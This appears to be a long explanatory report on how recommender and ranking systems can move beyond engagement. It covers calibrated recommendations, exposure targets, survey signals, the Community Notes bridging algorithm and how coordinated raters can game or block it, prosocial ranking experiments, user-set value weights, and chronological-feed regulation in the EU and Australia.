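bonus = α ÷ √(1 + β × showings)

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.01, a new item gets a bonus of 0.10, which falls to 0.05 after 300 showings and 0.01 after 9,900.

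To measure the value of new content, Gudmundsson and colleagues limited one group of users to content created before the test. They removed an equal amount of content at random for the comparison group, so both had catalogues of the same size. The gain in successful sessions from new content was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. For example, if new content had added 2% to successful sessions in North America in 2024, it would have added about 2.5% in 2025. Other changes between the two years may also have contributed to the increase.

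### Keeping room for smaller interests

Accurate data can still produce a one-sided list. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. If the system knows nothing else, a list of only romance films will match the genre of her next choice 70% of the time. Picking genres in proportion to her history would match it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

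Knowing more about individual films may not help. Suppose a viewer has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, and the top film in each genre has a 10% chance of being her choice when she wants that genre. In Steck's data, the tenth most popular romance film's chance of being chosen within its genre was about 2.1 times lower than the top action film's. With that ratio, the tenth romance film has an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.10/2.1 = 0.033, while the top action film has a chance of 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030. The ten most probable films are therefore all romances. If she watches all ten, romance rises from 70% to 73% of her history, which favors romance even more in the next list.

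Calibration keeps a list in proportion to the user's several interests. Steck's method re-ranks the films by balancing their predicted appeal against a penalty for getting the proportions wrong:

list score = (1 − λ) × total predicted appeal − λ × miscalibration

miscalibration = Σ p(g) × log(p(g) ÷ q(g))

Here p(g) is genre g's share of the user's history and q(g) is its share of the list, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero. For this user, a list of seven romance and three action films scores 0, a list of eight and two scores 0.03, and a list of ten romances scores about 1.13. The table shows average results for ten-film lists from MovieLens data. Recall is the share of held-out films from the user's history that appear in the list.

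| λ | Recall | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

A moderate correction reduces accuracy only slightly, while a nearly perfect one cuts it by more than half. But recall may overstate the loss, because the held-out films come from the same skewed history, which leaves out any action film that a user might have enjoyed but never came across.

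Unlike calibration, diversification aims to make the items in a list less alike. With only two genres, the most diverse list would be half romance and half action, whatever the user prefers. Diversification can also introduce new genres, whereas strict calibration can keep someone in a filter bubble. Steck therefore suggests mixing the user's history with a broader target. Suppose a user's history is 70% romance and 30% action, and the broader target is split evenly across ten genres. If the broader target gets a weight of 10%, the list would aim for 64% romance, 28% action and 1% of each other genre.

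A survey also called *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) found that 88% of 53 papers relied on recorded data and only one ran an online experiment. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) reports a field test in which calibrating the mix of popular and obscure items reduced popularity bias while maintaining engagement.

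A user's full history can also be a poor target for calibration. Lin et al. (2024) describe a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then moved to historical novels and finally to science fiction. If she read at the same rate for all ten years, calibrating to her full history would still give her 70% thrillers. Giving recent choices more weight would help, but those choices may reflect what the recommender showed her.

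### Controlling exposure over time

A one-off correction may not last, because the feedback loop can recreate the imbalance. De Pasquale and colleagues recommend setting exposure targets over a longer period, which can also involve smaller trade-offs than enforcing them in every list.

Suppose a music service makes 100 recommendations on Monday and 100 on Tuesday, and wants 40 of the 200 to go to local bands. A hit has a 0.60 chance of a click on both days. A local song has a 0.20 chance on Monday, but a festival raises it to 0.55 on Tuesday. Compared with recommending only hits, recommending 20 local songs each day loses 9 expected clicks, while recommending all 40 on Tuesday loses 2.

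A proportional controller can capture most of this saving without a forecast. It boosts local songs according to how far they have fallen behind a steady pace towards the target:

adjusted score = click probability + γ × shortfall

If γ is 0.02, the boost stays just below 0.40 on Monday, so the service recommends only hits. On Tuesday local songs quickly catch up. They finish with 38 recommendations, and the service loses 1.9 clicks. If the festival were cancelled and their click probability stayed at 0.20, they would get only about 20 recommendations. A higher γ would bring the service closer to its target but lose more clicks.

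The best target also depends on how creators react. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 210 users and three creators. Creator 1 appeals to two groups of 100 users each, creator 2 mainly to a group of ten, and creator 3 to almost nobody. If the recommender shows every user their best match, creator 2 receives less than 5% of recommendations and probably leaves, since creators in the model need about 10% to stay. The value per recommendation for the group of ten then falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

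Guaranteeing every creator a minimum share of exposure can keep creators who might otherwise leave, but it also forces users to see poor content. Basing the guarantee on how relevant each creator is to users can keep relevant creators without promoting those whose content is poor.

Helping the small group still means worse recommendations for some other users. If creator 2 gets 25 of the 210 recommendations, their chance of staying is about 87%. Fifteen of those recommendations go to people who would have preferred creator 1, at a loss of 0.5 each, or 7.5 in total. If creator 2 stays, the ten people in the small group avoid a loss of 0.7 each, or 7 in total. So in this case the main argument for the guarantee is fairness to a minority, not a higher total. This is a worked model, and a live test would have to measure how much exposure real creators need.

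### What better data can't repair

Weighting and exploration do not restore preferences that have changed. If recommendations have made someone a poker fan, better data will give a more accurate estimate of how much they like poker now, but not of what they would have liked otherwise.

Correcting the data also doesn't fix a bad ranking goal. If a platform ranks posts by how many replies it expects them to get, a more accurate estimate may push an infuriating post even higher. To stop rewarding such posts, the platform would have to change what it ranks for.

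## What can replace engagement as the goal of ranking?

A platform can keep most of its ranking system and change what the system predicts. The system could predict how a user would answer a survey question, or whether people with opposing views would both approve of a post, instead of predicting the next reply. The platform could also let users choose the goal, or stop predicting and list posts by time.

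### Surveys and quality ratings

To use a survey in ranking, a platform asks a small random sample of users a question about one post, such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then predicts how everyone else would answer, as YouTube does, and adds the prediction to the weighted sum that orders the feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys.

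The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow bell curves and the system picks whichever of two posts has the higher prediction, about 56% of its picks will be the one the user would rate higher.

Even rough predictions can change what people see. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by how users were predicted to answer a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%. Facebook also used negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict what people would dislike. Using those predictions in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

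A quality score is the same for every viewer. For example, paid raters can judge a sample of items, and a model then extends their judgements to the rest, as YouTube does for borderline videos. Demoting poor content often reduces engagement at first and increases it later. Facebook stopped using some quality scores, including one that demoted clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but eventually rose. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so they could easily reject a change that would eventually benefit them.

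The evidence that surveys bring a similar benefit is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

Creators can recruit friends to like their posts, but not to answer a random survey, because they can't choose who receives it. They can still copy whatever the prediction model associates with good answers, such as a thoughtful tone. The company also chooses the question, and small differences in wording can change the answers. For example, people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company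 asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

### Approval across a divide

When people say what they want to see, they often prefer their own side, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. A 2020 Facebook study gave this idea some support, since comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that engaged a uniform one.

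The best-documented example is Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. The algorithm doesn't reorder the feed, but a platform could apply the same idea to posts.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict the rating that user u gives note n:

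predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

In the current system, a rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The global mean, μ, reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater's intercept, iᵤ, reflects how much more or less generous this rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. The algorithm infers viewpoints from who rates which notes as helpful, without being given anyone's politics.

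Suppose 1,000 people rate two notes. Of these raters, 900 lean left and have a viewpoint factor of 1, and 100 lean right and have a factor of −1. For every rater, μ + iᵤ is 0.4.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 100% | 85% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0% | 85% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 90% | 85% |
| Note's viewpoint factor, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
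| Note's intercept, iₙ | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Note A would win a simple vote, but the formula attributes most of its support to a shared viewpoint. The left-leaning raters' average of 1 is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5, and the right-leaning raters' average of 0 is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5. Another thousand left-leaning supporters would not raise the note's intercept.

Even if no right-leaning rater had taken part, note A's intercept would be only about 0.1. The algorithm penalizes large intercepts five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so it attributes one-sided support mainly to viewpoint. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40 and it passes several other checks. Only note B has a high enough intercept.

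### Accurate notes that arrive late

The notes that X publishes seem mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and others in which notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45–62%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts that received notes with estimates of how those posts would have done without notes, and found that notes also reduced views, likes and replies.

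But notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and roughly 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then. If reshares follow the same pattern, a note that halves the remaining reshares prevents only about 10% of the total.

Most notes never appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share X publishes fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. One reason is that the algorithm keeps a note's intercept low until enough ratings arrive, as though every note began with about nine ratings that showed no helpfulness. A note as good as note B would need 72 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other condition of the core algorithm, and found that a third would have qualified with enough further ratings like those they already had. But many notes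 soon stop receiving ratings.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong on eight measures as those of several notes that X has published. On past data, this rule would have published 35,945 additional notes, which raters judged to be about as good as those that only X's system published. Notes that both the rule and X's system chose would have qualified a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the rule, a small improvement on a delay of more than a day.

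AI can help write community notes faster, but people still have to rate them. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) cites figures from the publication Indicator showing that eight AI contributors wrote about half of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Meta's Community Notes have produced far fewer corrections than professional fact-checking. Mündges compares about 50,000 notes in the United States over a year and a half with more than 49 million items with fact-checking labels in the EU in 2025. Fact-checking labels spread automatically to copies of the same claim, but each copy needs its own note. Meta also reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it doesn't reduce the reach of posts with notes. In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. Its Oversight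 Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, warned that notes are not a sufficient replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

### Faking and blocking agreement

Anyone who wants to publish a bad note has to fake approval from both sides, which is harder than buying likes. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include X staff, tested how well the core formula resists this. Up to 10.7% of notes that had at least ten ratings but scored below the median could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings each. The test left out X's other defences, such as its detection of groups that rate together, and X has since added protections against this kind of manipulation.

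Blocking a good note requires disapproval from only one side. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, 5–20% of raters could suppress the notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters always marked down notes they found helpful enough to publish, X's filter for unreliable raters stopped working and no helpful notes appeared. Real saboteurs would probably be less consistent, and would also face the defences outside the core algorithm.

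*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes estimating each rater's quality. In one test, the researchers replaced the ratings of 1,000 people with partisan, random or always favourable ones. These raters' quality scores averaged 0.475, compared with 1.001 for honest raters.

Sincere raters can also block accurate notes. Mündges argues that the system gives partisans a veto, so correct notes on very popular falsehoods stay hidden even after thousands of people have rated them. Bridging takes the decision about what is good away from the company, but it works badly for facts that one side won't accept.

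### Bridging in whole feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and related ideas on Facebook, Reddit and X. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied these rankings to the feeds of randomly chosen participants for several months around the 2024 US presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people, including a control group with normal feeds.

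The table shows each ranking's effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations (SD).

| Ranking | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | Not significant |
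| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt less warm towards their own party. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but that effect was only on feelings towards the other party.

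The effect is tiny and could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no real effects and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction, although they shared a control group. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy or support for political violence.

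Changing the rankings affected use only slightly. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so X's normal ranking was not maximizing the time these people spent there. Participants rated their experiences on the platforms 0.038 SD lower overall, and 0.068 SD lower with Add News. Adopting Add News might therefore reduce hostility slightly but make users less happy with the platform. The study covered only desktop browsers, and changing phone feeds too might have had a larger effect.

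Creators had no reason to adapt, because the extension changed only the participants' feeds. If a whole platform adopted such a ranking, politicians might write more constructive posts, or they might add a few compassionate phrases to the same attacks. The researchers removed a measure meant to detect nuance because it mostly tracked the length of comments, so a creator could have scored higher on it by writing more.

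### Letting users set the goal

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoid choosing a goal for everyone. They use the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues' audit of X, which come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1:

post's score = Σ weight of value × strength of value in the post

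Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, power a weight of −0.5 and everything else 0. A post that scores 4 for caring and 0 for power gets 4 points. A post that scores 5 for caring and 4 for power gets 5 − 2 = 3, so it ranks lower despite expressing more caring.

In the first of two experiments, 141 X users compared two rankings of posts from their own feeds, X's own and one based on a single value that the user had rated highly in a questionnaire. Participants identified the value-based feed in 76.1% of trials, while guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89.7% for caring but only 47.1% for avoiding upsetting other people, though only 17 participants tested the latter.

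In the second experiment, 250 users set the weights with sliders. People who changed one value recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the correlation between the weights they chose and their questionnaire answers averaged only 0.39. Noise may explain some of the mismatch, but people may also want their feeds to differ from their personal priorities. For example, someone who values ambition at work may not want to spend the evening reading about it.

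These results show that the controls do roughly what users ask, but not that users prefer the resulting feeds or would keep using them. The sliders also reordered only posts that X's engagement-based ranking had already selected.

On most platforms, only a few per cent of users touch any ranking controls other than following accounts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible controls. Defaults can matter even more. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, only 0.72% turned the option on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Because so few people use controls, most keep the engagement-based feed, and a platform loses little by offering them.

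A control that affects other people's feeds also becomes a target for manipulation. Some Twitter users reported posts to help their own account or cause, and some platforms now limit the influence of such signals. Value weights affect only the user's own feed, but creators could still game them by learning which phrases the language model classifies as caring.

### Switching personalization off

A chronological feed removes the prediction altogether, and the drop in use is much clearer. When Facebook tested a mostly chronological feed in 2018, time spent fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the trial around the 2020 election, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. People in Twitter's long-term chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

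Removing the ranking can also remove its quality filters, which may be why the chronological feeds in the 2020 trial contained more untrustworthy content. In Twitter's chronological group, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher.

Creators can game a chronological feed by posting constantly. If someone follows 50 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 50 times a day, half the posts in their feed will come from that one account. Users decide what is good by choosing whom to follow, but past recommendations may have influenced those choices, as in the X trial, where people kept following the activists they had found through the algorithm.

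Some governments want platforms to offer this choice even if it reduces engagement. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the first group of very large platforms since August 2023, requires each of their recommender systems to have at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. The article doesn't require the alternative to be chronological or the default. A list of the most popular posts, identical for everyone, could satisfy it while still rewarding engagement and increasing popularity bias.

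In September 2026 Australia's government unveiled a bill that would make platforms show users a pop-up that lets them opt out of the algorithm, with fines of up to A$109 million, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that both new and existing users would get the notification. People would have to act to leave the personalized feed, although some coverage described the plan as making algorithms opt-in.

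Pearlman reports that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, with personalization off until the user chooses it. On Twitter, where people had to find the setting themselves, between 1% and 10% opted out of the algorithmic feed. Meta's experience with hidden likes suggests that an opt-in system would affect far more people than an opt-out setting. A pop-up might have an effect in between, since users would at least see the choice.

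In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes platforms' objection that people say they prefer feeds without algorithms but use them less, and replies that less scrolling may be good for society even if it is bad for the companies. Lower use also doesn't prove that users are worse off, because they may have regretted some of the time they used to spend scrolling. If only one company offered a feed without algorithms, it could lose users to rivals with more compelling feeds. A law requiring those rivals to offer the same choice would reduce that risk.
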